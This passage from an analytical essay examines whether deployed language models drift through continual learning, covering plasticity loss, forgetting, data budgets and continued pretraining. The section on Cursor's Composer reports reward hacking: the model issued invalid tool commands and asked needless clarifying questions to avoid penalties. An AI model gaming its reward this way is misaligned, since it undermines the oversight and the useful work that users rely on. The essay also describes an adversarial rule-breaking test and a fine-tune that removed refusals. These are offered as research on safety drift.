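Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few little-used units a fresh start as training goes on. It works like this:

1. Take an ordinary training step.
2. Update a usefulness score u for every hidden unit. If h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights on its outgoing connections, the new score is 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|. A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if later units hardly use its output.
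3. Add one to each unit's age. Units below a set age are exempt from replacement.
4. Multiply the number of eligible units in each layer by a small replacement rate and add the result to that layer's counter.
5. When the counter passes 1, pick the eligible unit with the lowest score. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero, and take 1 off the counter.

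With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵, the counter rises by about 0.005 per step, so the layer gets a new unit about every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives the unit a score of zero, so without the age exemption it would be replaced next.

The method prevented plasticity loss in the test with 100 classes and did better than every other method on the ImageNet pairs. L2 regularization, a much older technique that penalizes large weights, also kept the network improving over at least 5,000 pairs. These results show that gradient-trained networks don't have to lose plasticity, at least at this size. The networks were tiny compared with language models, and Dohare and colleagues noted that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much.

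### Eight languages and a Vietnamese probe

The nearest thing to such a study is *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026), which trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. (Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the ImageNet study.) The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, in blocks of 5 billion tokens. The sequence then repeated with newly sampled text, for up to 48 cycles.

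At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because the other eight languages would help little with it. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve and reported it as a percentage change from the first cycle. They cleared the optimizer's running averages at the start of every block, so any plasticity loss had to be in the weights.

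At first, training on the other languages mostly made Vietnamese easier to learn. The area shrank by 0.5 percent for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5 percent for the largest, but the trend later reversed in every model. To locate the reversal more precisely, the researchers added probes after some of the Chinese and German blocks, smoothed the results and took the lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss. By this measure, plasticity loss began after 6 blocks for the two smallest models (5 and 12 million parameters), 16 blocks at 27 million, 18 at 39 million, 54 at both 53 and 83 million, 62 at 106 million and 118 at 314 million.

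The "onset" is the point at which the model learned Vietnamese best. Learning slowly got worse after that, but no model stopped learning.

The worsening was also small. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had trouble seeing it because the language that came just before a probe could shift the area by as much as 2 percent. The 27-million-parameter model took 320 billion tokens, four times as many as it took to reach its onset, to lose what it had gained since the first cycle. For comparison, its area was about 12 percent smaller than the 5-million-parameter model's, so a change of about a percent is like the difference between two models of slightly different size.

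The early part of these curves matters as much for premise (2) as the late part. Over its first 118 blocks, or 590 billion tokens, the largest model tended to get better at learning Vietnamese as it trained on other data, so its earlier updates were making later ones more effective.

If forgotten abilities are only hidden and come back after brief retraining, a slowdown this small would add little to the training needed to recover them. This is an inference from separate experiments, because nobody tested these models for abilities they had once had.

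Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then tested whether the changes of language caused the plasticity loss. They trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, so the task never changed, and these models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to lose its early gains, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt changes seem to speed up plasticity loss, but they are not its only cause.

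### No smoking gun

The researchers also checked the models for the internal changes that had accompanied plasticity loss in image networks. Units in a GPT-style model rarely become completely inactive, because the usual type still passes a small signal when its input is negative. So the researchers counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1 percent of its layer's average. More than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80 percent in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

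Weight size was no better at predicting how well the models learned. The 106-million model's weights shrank between the 8th and 20th cycles while its learning was getting worse, and the 53-million model's weights grew while its learning was improving. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because language models rescale the signals between layers, so a step of a given size changes the output less when the weights are large.

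A third possible cause, specific to language models, is a change in how widely attention heads spread their attention. An attention head sets how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one. If p_i is the share of attention that goes to token i, the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i measures this spread. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90 percent of the maximum, since it then does little more than average all the earlier tokens. They called it collapsed if its average entropy was below 10 percent of the maximum, since nearly all its attention then goes to very few tokens. In some models, whole layers became lazy or collapsed. But the share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million-parameter one, although both were losing plasticity.

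The researchers concluded that they had found no "smoking gun". So an operator cannot yet tell from a model's weights or activity whether it is losing the ability to learn, and has to run a probe to find out.

### How far does the pattern stretch?

Larger models reached their onset later, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the onset, and P is the number of parameters outside the token table. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8. In earlier work on image tasks, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* that wider networks lost less plasticity, but some loss remained even in networks too large for a single graphics processor.

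For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 1,800 blocks, or 9 trillion tokens, for 7 billion parameters. For a trillion parameters, it gives about 540 trillion tokens, but that model would be over 3,000 times larger than the largest one in the data.

The exponent has a standard error of 0.1027. The eight results fix the line best near the middle of their range, at about 42 million parameters, and an error in the slope matters more the further the line extends from there. Standard regression arithmetic on the published onsets gives these ranges:

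| Parameters | Predicted onset | 95 percent range for the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 4.2 trillion |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion tokens | 2.4 to 34 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion tokens | 42 to 7,000 trillion |

Even these ranges assume that onset follows a power law. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which matched the eight onsets almost as well (a typical error of 11.8 blocks, compared with 11.5 for the power law). The straight line predicts an onset at about 1,800 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. A curve that adds a fixed number of blocks for each tenfold increase in size predicts only 1.6 trillion. That curve fits worse and gives the smallest model an impossible negative onset, and the power law did best when the researchers predicted each model's onset from the other seven. But eight small models,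 two pairs of which shared the same onset, are too little data to determine when onset would occur at a trillion parameters.

### Pretraining may use up the margin

The law counts tokens from the start of training, so it includes pretraining as well as online updates. This matters most for small models, which developers often train for a very long time because they are cheap to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The law predicts an onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size, with a range of roughly 2.6 to 39 trillion, so this model may have passed its onset before it was released. A trillion-parameter model with the same pretraining would still have most of its margin left, even at the low end of the range above. These estimates are uncertain because the law comes from runs that held the learning rate constant after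 a warm-up, while developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining.

There is separate evidence that very long pretraining makes small models harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of the same model, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. The model was OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance matched that of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion.

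The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, not far from the 1.8 trillion that the onset law gives for this size. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which also fits the law. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the Vietnamese probe tested how well a model learns something new, while much of what Springer and colleagues found was extra damage to what the model already knew. When they taught the models to handle images, for example, the longest-trained versions learned the new task as well as the others but lost more of their old abilities.

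To find out why, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

They also worked through a simple case that shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Write σ_n for the strength of the nth feature, d for the width of the network and γ for the size of the noise. When the network learns one more feature, its loss after the noise changes by at least

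(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n

Learning the feature lowers the loss by about σ_n², but the noise can then disrupt that feature, which raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ_n. Learning strong features still helps on balance, but each new feature weaker than 2dγ² makes the disturbed network worse. The fine detail that a network learns late in training is therefore easily lost.

If this carries over to large models, an overtrained model may be harder to improve, but an update of a given size would disturb more of its existing behaviour than it would in a model trained for less time. Developers therefore couldn't rely on heavy training to keep a model close to the version they tested.

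### Can developers prevent it?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that training in successive stages would not work if plasticity loss were severe, and makes the same argument about forgetting. Developers also use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both can reduce plasticity loss.

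The multilingual experiment weakens this reply, because the models that lost plasticity there had layer normalization and the usual amount of weight decay. In Dohare and colleagues' small networks, a different kind of normalization and the Adam optimizer each made plasticity loss worse in the long run. A pipeline with a handful of stages is also a weak test, since plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. The success of today's pipelines is therefore good evidence that a model can take several large updates, but weak evidence about whether it can take thousands of small ones.

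Developers could use more weight decay than they do. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is usually 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter.

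Developers may have missed this because choosing a model by its pretraining loss can mean choosing the less adaptable version. For the longer-trained model, raising weight decay (λ) from 0.1 to 0.3 made the loss after pretraining slightly worse, at 2.621 instead of 2.609, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The study doesn't show that weight decay preserves plasticity over a long series of updates, because no model was fine-tuned on many tasks in a row.

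Gradual change is another possible remedy. Liu and Mou point out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to an unrelated one, which rarely happens in life. In one of their tests, a small network had to memorize random labels for pictures of digits as the labels kept changing. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 rounds. When each set of labels blended into the next in steps of 2 percent, accuracy stayed almost perfect. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a short way, so gradient descent can follow, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network stuck with poor weights. They prove this for an idealized case in which each change is small and the loss surface keeps its basic shape.

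The data for a model that learns from everyday use would probably change gradually more often than abruptly, so the model's plasticity should last longer than the image experiments suggest. But gradual change alone can't fully prevent plasticity loss, because the multilingual models also lost plasticity when trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

Resets have had less success with language so far. Liu and Mou tested a method that restarts inactive units on two artificial text tasks, using a single block of a small language model, and it did poorly. One likely reason is that such models have few fully inactive units to restart. L2 regularization also failed there, although it had worked well on images. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise, did preserve the ability to learn. Nobody has yet reported whether any of these methods would have delayed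 the onset of plasticity loss in the multilingual experiment. Training a fresh low-rank adapter for each task is also a kind of reset, though it leaves the underlying weights unchanged.

Rich Sutton, who helped develop continual backpropagation, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the interview in which he called forgetting "totally curable", Sutton describes a cure in two parts. Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the network learns from experience, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. Continual backpropagation keeps supplying new units. If this works, it would deal with both forgetting and plasticity loss. But Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the cure to an existing one, because the network has to learn how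 to learn while it learns everything else. Sutton hopes to have the combination working within a couple of years.

A cruder solution is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to train on a large amount of new data. For a large language model, it can cost millions of dollars each time. Retraining restores plasticity completely because the new network starts from random weights. So even severe plasticity loss would limit drift only within a single unbroken chain of updates. A company that keeps its data and can afford to retrain could keep releasing models that differ more and more from the one it first tested.

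## Does one deployed copy see enough data to change much?

Premise (3) is that each deployed copy has little data to learn from. How much this limits drift depends on whether the operator discards each update when the task ends, keeps it for one user or organisation, or uses everyone's data to update a single shared model.

### Temporary, private and shared updates

Test-time training briefly fine-tunes a model on the few examples in a task, then restores the original weights after the model answers. This can greatly improve accuracy. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on puzzles from ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. With only the examples in its prompt, the model solved none of the eight test puzzles. With brief training, using settings it chose itself, it answered correctly in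 20 percent of attempts, and in 72.5 percent after reinforcement learning had taught it to choose better settings. The researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with good settings, so these scores don't show how well it would do on ARC as a whole.

The gain cannot accumulate across tasks, however large it is. The model updates its weights for one task, answers, and then returns to the tested weights, so every task starts from the same weights. This prevents drift because the operator discards each update, and it would do so even if the network never forgot anything. The model may still be more capable in use than in a test that leaves out these temporary updates, so a developer should test it with them switched on. The reinforcement learning that taught the model to choose its settings makes a lasting update, which counts as drift if it happens after release.

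Updates kept for a single user can accumulate, but serving them is expensive. A server normally runs many users' requests through the same weights at once, which the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out would not work if each user had separate weights. The essay predicts that customers are more likely to be companies, each paying for a model that keeps learning from its code, documents and internal messages. Low-rank adapters reduce the cost because one server can hold many of them in memory and use them all in the same batch, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *LoRA Without Regret*.

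The shortage of data is harder to solve with engineering. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) contrasts a model that summarizes documents, which processes thousands of them, with a model that works as an employee, which may be given an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. Baseten sells infrastructure for running specialized models, so it has an interest in concluding that narrow models learn more easily. But the contrast is fair, and premise (3) looks most plausible for the model that works as an employee.

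### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a rough upper limit on what a model can learn from feedback. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p and learns only whether it succeeded. On average, the verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.72 when p is 0.8 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. A model that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, therefore learns almost nothing from one more verdict.

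Text gives a model far more information than reinforcement learning rewards do, because the model learns to predict every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines estimates that when an episode is thousands of tokens long, a model learns roughly a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from training on text.

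A worked example shows what this means for a deployed model. Assume that:

- a busy user gives the model 50 tasks a day on 250 days a year
- the model gets one pass-or-fail verdict per task, worth a full bit
- each task brings in 2,000 tokens of text the model has not seen, mostly documents and code
- each of those tokens carries 3 bits
- no two users supply the same information, and the operator may train on all of it

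| | One user | Organisation of 1,000 | Service with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 12,500 | 12.5 million | 12.5 billion |
| Information in verdicts | 12,500 bits | 12.5 million bits | 12.5 billion bits |
| New text | 25 million tokens | 25 billion tokens | 25 trillion tokens |
| Information in text | 75 million bits | 75 billion bits | 75 trillion bits |

The last two assumptions are generous, especially for the larger groups, because colleagues share documents and many customers forbid training on their data. A model also gets less than 3 bits from text it already predicts well. These figures are therefore upper limits, and the real amounts could easily be ten times smaller.

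For comparison, Thinking Machines estimates that one of its mathematics training runs contained 320,000 bits of information (10,000 problems with 32 answers each), and that the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, contained 5.3 million. At one verdict per task, a single user would need about 26 years to supply the smaller amount and 424 years to supply the larger. The organisation would supply the larger amount in about five months, and the million-user service would do so in less than an hour, assuming an eight-hour working day.

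The text row supports premise (3) less well. A single user's text contains about 14 times as much information as all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's verdicts. The organisation's 25 billion tokens are comparable to the 30 billion that one team used to turn a general model into one specialised in law. If the operator trains on the text users write and supply, as well as on whether they were satisfied, a company is hardly short of data, although a single person still is.

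### Why a few bits can matter

A limit on how many bits a model can learn about its data does not limit how much its behaviour can change. For example, if a model can already write in eight styles, three bits are enough to select one, and every page it writes afterwards may look different.

Beren Millidge builds on this idea in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. Reinforcement learning provides so few bits of information that it should be very slow, yet it often improves a language model noticeably within ten steps. Millidge suggests that this is because nearly all the information in a reward is relevant to the task, unlike most of the information in text. The reward therefore moves the weights only a short distance but in a very precise direction, and in a large model a small move can change behaviour a lot.

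Millidge accepts that the shortage of bits still matters for anything the model is far from being able to do. A model can't learn a language from scratch through rewards, and it learns nothing from them until it sometimes succeeds. By this account, one user's 12,500 verdicts could do a lot to redirect the model's existing abilities but very little to teach it a new body of knowledge. Premise (3) would then protect against some gains in capability, but much less against changes in propensity.

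### Making a small library go further

Training directly on a small collection of documents works badly. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. The model then scored lower than before on multiple-choice questions about these documents, which it had to answer without seeing the text.

They then used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to expand the collection. It listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote passages on how each pair or group of three was related. A text with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. Training on them raised the score from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, a gain 80 percent as large as the original model got from looking up passages in the texts. Simply rewording the texts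 helped much less, and the benefit fell off quickly.

Under the assumptions above, one busy user supplies 1.3 million tokens in 13 working days. That is enough to change what a model knows, if someone pays for the expansion.

The expansion adds no facts about the texts, however, and Yang and colleagues derived a ceiling from this. In their simplified model, the texts state some links between items, and the synthetic passages spell out further links that follow from chains of stated ones. After t rounds, the share of all links that the trained model knows is about

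p + C (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)ᵗ)

where p is the share stated in the texts, C is the share that chains can ever add, μ(k) is the proportion of pairs of kind k, and a_k is the chance that a round fills in such a pair. The bracket rises from 0 towards 1, so knowledge levels off at p + C. The measured scores were still rising in proportion to the logarithm of the token count at 455 million, so the experiment did not reach the plateau. But the formula does support premise (3) in one respect. A copy that receives no new documents will eventually run out of things to learn from the old ones.

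The smaller model may have been learning from GPT-4 instead of from the books. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, says that a stronger writer was chosen deliberately, because the aim was to test how efficiently a model can use data, not whether it can learn without a stronger model's help. GPT-4 scored only 51.3 percent without the texts, so its own knowledge of them can hardly account for the whole result.

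Zweiger and colleagues showed that a model can also do the expanding itself. Their system, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes out several of its implications.
2. Software trains a low-rank adapter on what the model wrote.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers reinforce the kinds of writing that led to the best answers, and repeat.

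Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone raised its share of correct answers only slightly, from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. Training it on implications it wrote itself raised the share to 39.7 percent before SEAL's reinforcement learning and 47.0 percent after two rounds of it. Implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3 percent. When the model learned 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8 percent with SEAL's implications and 39.4 percent with GPT-4.1's.

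During the reinforcement stage, SEAL needs a set of questions with known answers for each passage, and each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for reinforcement learning. It also does nothing to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. O'Neill and colleagues saw similar forgetting with their invented facts.

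### A hundred hostile conversations

SEAL learns from documents, but a deployed model also gets feedback on what it does. It usually gets that feedback only once per situation, because nobody can replay a customer's conversation to try a different response. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much a model can learn under that restriction.

Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker had up to three attempts in each scenario and used the outcome of each attempt to plan the next. A small program checked for broken rules. Before training, Qwen3-8B obeyed every rule in 27.2 percent of scenarios. It then went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, while a second GPU trained an adapter on the results and repeatedly loaded the new version into the running model.

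The system gets more out of its data by storing each conversation and training on it repeatedly, for up to a set number of steps, before deleting it. But the stored conversations come from earlier versions of the model, so they become less relevant as the weights change.

The other way is text feedback, which the system uses for self-distillation. After a failed defence, a slowly changing copy of the model is given a message saying that the user's request was an attack and that the rules come first. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's. The model therefore gets a correction at every token instead of one verdict on the whole answer.

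| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Success on all groups at the end | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback kept in the prompt, weights frozen | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ (verdicts only) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO (verdicts only) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation (text feedback) | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

Rehearsal accounted for much of this. When the system kept conversations for only one training step, self-distillation ended at 45.3 percent instead of 75.2. REINFORCE++ improved from 31.2 to 43.9 percent when Fallah and colleagues raised the limit from 1 step to 25, but its training collapsed at 50, while self-distillation still worked.

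These are striking results for so little data. A hundred scenarios with at most three attempts each give at most 300 verdicts, or 300 bits. The text feedback added hardly any information, because the messages came from a few fixed templates, but it let the model apply what it already knew about attacks and rules. This fits Millidge's account of why a few well-targeted bits can have a large effect.

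The experiment covers one model and one narrow skill. The final scores include scenarios that the model had trained on, so the column for unseen groups is the better measure of what it learned. The researchers measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the model may have lost other abilities. Even so, the result counts against premise (3) for propensities. Developers test whether a model sticks to its rules under pressure before they release it, and here that behaviour changed a great deal after a hundred conversations. The model improved because the reward favoured obeying the rules, but nothing in the method guarantees improvement. It took even fewer examples, only ten, to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests.

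### One model, updated from everyone's use

The clearest case of pooled learning in a commercial product is Tab, the model in the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but if each one yielded one bit of information, Tab would need only about 19 minutes to collect as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in its entire training.

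Cursor wanted Tab to stay quiet when it was likely to be wrong. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

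The method needs on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. A full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a change in propensity more than in capability.

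In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a more capable model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. Turn users' reactions into rewards.
3. Compute an update to all the weights.
4. Run the updated model through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
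5. Release it if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of the model in one day. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. The model's code was 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the project, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, and we can't calculate a rate of drift from them because Cursor doesn't say how many updates produced them.

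Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor did not want. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply.

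Cursor argues that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This is partly true, but monitoring exposed the problem with the clarifying questions, and a company that tracked only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. More data does not prevent this sort of drift, and it gives the model more chances to find any flaw in the reward.

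Cursor's experience with Composer also offers some support for premise (3). Users' reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress, and a single user in the worked example would take 40 years to produce even one billion tokens. A hundred scenarios were enough for Fallah and colleagues because a program returned a clear result for each attempt. The amount of data one copy needs therefore depends heavily on how noisy its feedback is.

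Cursor has since made the feedback more precise. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method in which software inserts a text hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools just before it called one that didn't exist. Cursor used this method in training before release. If it worked as well on live data, the model would learn more from each conversation. Cursor is also looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each version would drift in its own direction.

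### Will the returns level off?

Patel, who pointed out that copies could pool what they learn, also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from pooling. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel imagines AI consultants sent to many firms. Each of the first thousand learns a lot, the next thousand learn less, and the millionth is unlikely to see anything important that the others missed. Patel would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of deployed copies.

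If returns from extra copies follow a power law, their size depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose the nth copy adds n⁻ᵃ to what the shared model has learned. If a is 0.5, the model learns 32 times as much from a million copies as from a thousand. If a is 1, it learns about twice as much, and the total still grows without limit as copies are added. If a is 2, it learns less than 0.1% more, and the total approaches a fixed limit. Nobody has published a measurement of a for deployed models, so Patel's suggestion is a reasonable guess about the shape of the curve but doesn't establish how high it goes.

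The exponent should depend on how much of the useful knowledge is rare. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering a lesson, the chance that at least one copy encounters it is 0.1 percent with a thousand copies and 63 percent with a million. Such lessons may not be worth much in routine work. But in research or computer security, one unusual discovery can matter more than a thousand ordinary ones, so the millionth copy could still be valuable.

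The closest thing to a measured curve comes from agents whose weights stayed fixed. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) ran five leading models on 134 long tasks, from software engineering to formal mathematics, for at least 12 hours each. The agents could test their work, submit it for grading and try again. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

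where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the climb is. The fit was extremely close, and the curve also held for smaller sets of tasks that ran for 28 and 72 hours.

This shows that learning from experience can level off in a regular way, but it's weak evidence about weight updates. The agents improved by working on the task and keeping notes in their context, so neither forgetting in the weights nor plasticity loss could have caused the slowdown. The score was the best result so far, so it could never fall, and because the scale ended at 100, it had to flatten eventually. Progress on single tasks was also much less regular than the average, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

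*EdgeBench* also found that the speed at which new models learn during a task had doubled about every three months since September 2025, so a ceiling fitted to one model on a fixed set of tasks doesn't apply to its successor. The tasks can also change. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and generated harder ones during the run, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version.

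## Do replay and continued pretraining remove the limit?

A developer who pools users' data has plenty to train on, so the argument for limited drift depends mainly on forgetting. For that argument to hold, a long run on new text would have to destroy old abilities about as fast as it builds new ones. Developers have tested this on a large scale because updating a finished model costs much less than training a new one. They usually use continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on a large new body of text.

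### Raise the learning rate, lower it, add old text

The standard recipe has three steps:

1. Raise the learning rate to roughly its earlier peak.
2. Lower it gradually over the course of the new run.
3. Fill a share of every batch with text from the original training data (replay).

Raising the learning rate matters because developers usually cut it to about a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining, and a model adapts slowly to new text at that rate.

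Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested the change in learning rate without replay. Their model, Pythia-410M, had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection. They trained it further on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. It became better at predicting SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama, so its earlier training helped. But it got worse at predicting the Pile, especially with a higher peak learning rate.

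Gupta and colleagues also started from earlier saved versions of Pythia, but these learned SlimPajama no better than the final version did. They concluded that pretraining had not reduced the model's ability to learn. That fits the onset law for plasticity loss, since Pythia had been trained on only about half as many tokens as the largest model in the multilingual experiment had when its plasticity loss began.

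Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, added replay and used two models, with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters. They compared each updated model with one trained from scratch on both collections, which takes 600 billion tokens where the update takes 300 billion. Replayed tokens took the place of new ones, so replay did not make the update longer. The larger model's results were:

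| 10-billion-parameter model | Loss on the Pile (old) | Loss on SlimPajama (new) | Average loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 | 43.5 |
| Updated, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 47.5 |
| Updated, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 47.7 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 48.0 |

Without replay, the loss on new text fell by 0.24 nats and the loss on old text rose by 0.23, so the average barely changed, as the argument for limited drift predicts. But replacing 5% of the training tokens with old text cut the rise in old-text loss to 0.04 nats and kept the whole improvement on new text. Even without replay, the benchmark average rose by four points, so the average loss was a poor measure of what the model had become able to do.

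The updated model scored 28.8 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the retrained one scored 37.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that their models had seen too little data, and they cite a later project in which the same recipe raised the MMLU score.

A change of language caused far more forgetting. After 200 billion tokens of German without replay, the smaller model's loss on the Pile had risen by 1.39 nats, so it gave the correct token about a quarter of its former probability. With 1 percent replay the rise was 0.66 nats, with 5 percent it was 0.40, and with 25 percent it was 0.16. Using 25 percent replay instead of none increased the loss on German from 1.11 to 1.16. A model retrained on both datasets was slightly better on the Pile than the updated model and slightly worse on German.

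Some of the damage comes from raising the learning rate to resume training. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this and continued training on the same dataset, the Pile, the loss on the Pile still rose by up to 0.1 nats. When they switched to SlimPajama, it rose by up to 0.35 nats. They therefore suggested keeping the rate constant from one update to the next and lowering it only on a copy meant for release. A small model trained this way on three successive portions of SlimPajama forgot almost nothing, but little forgetting was to be expected because the subject matter did not change.

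The recipe also works at commercial scale. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens with 30 percent replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

### How little old text is enough?

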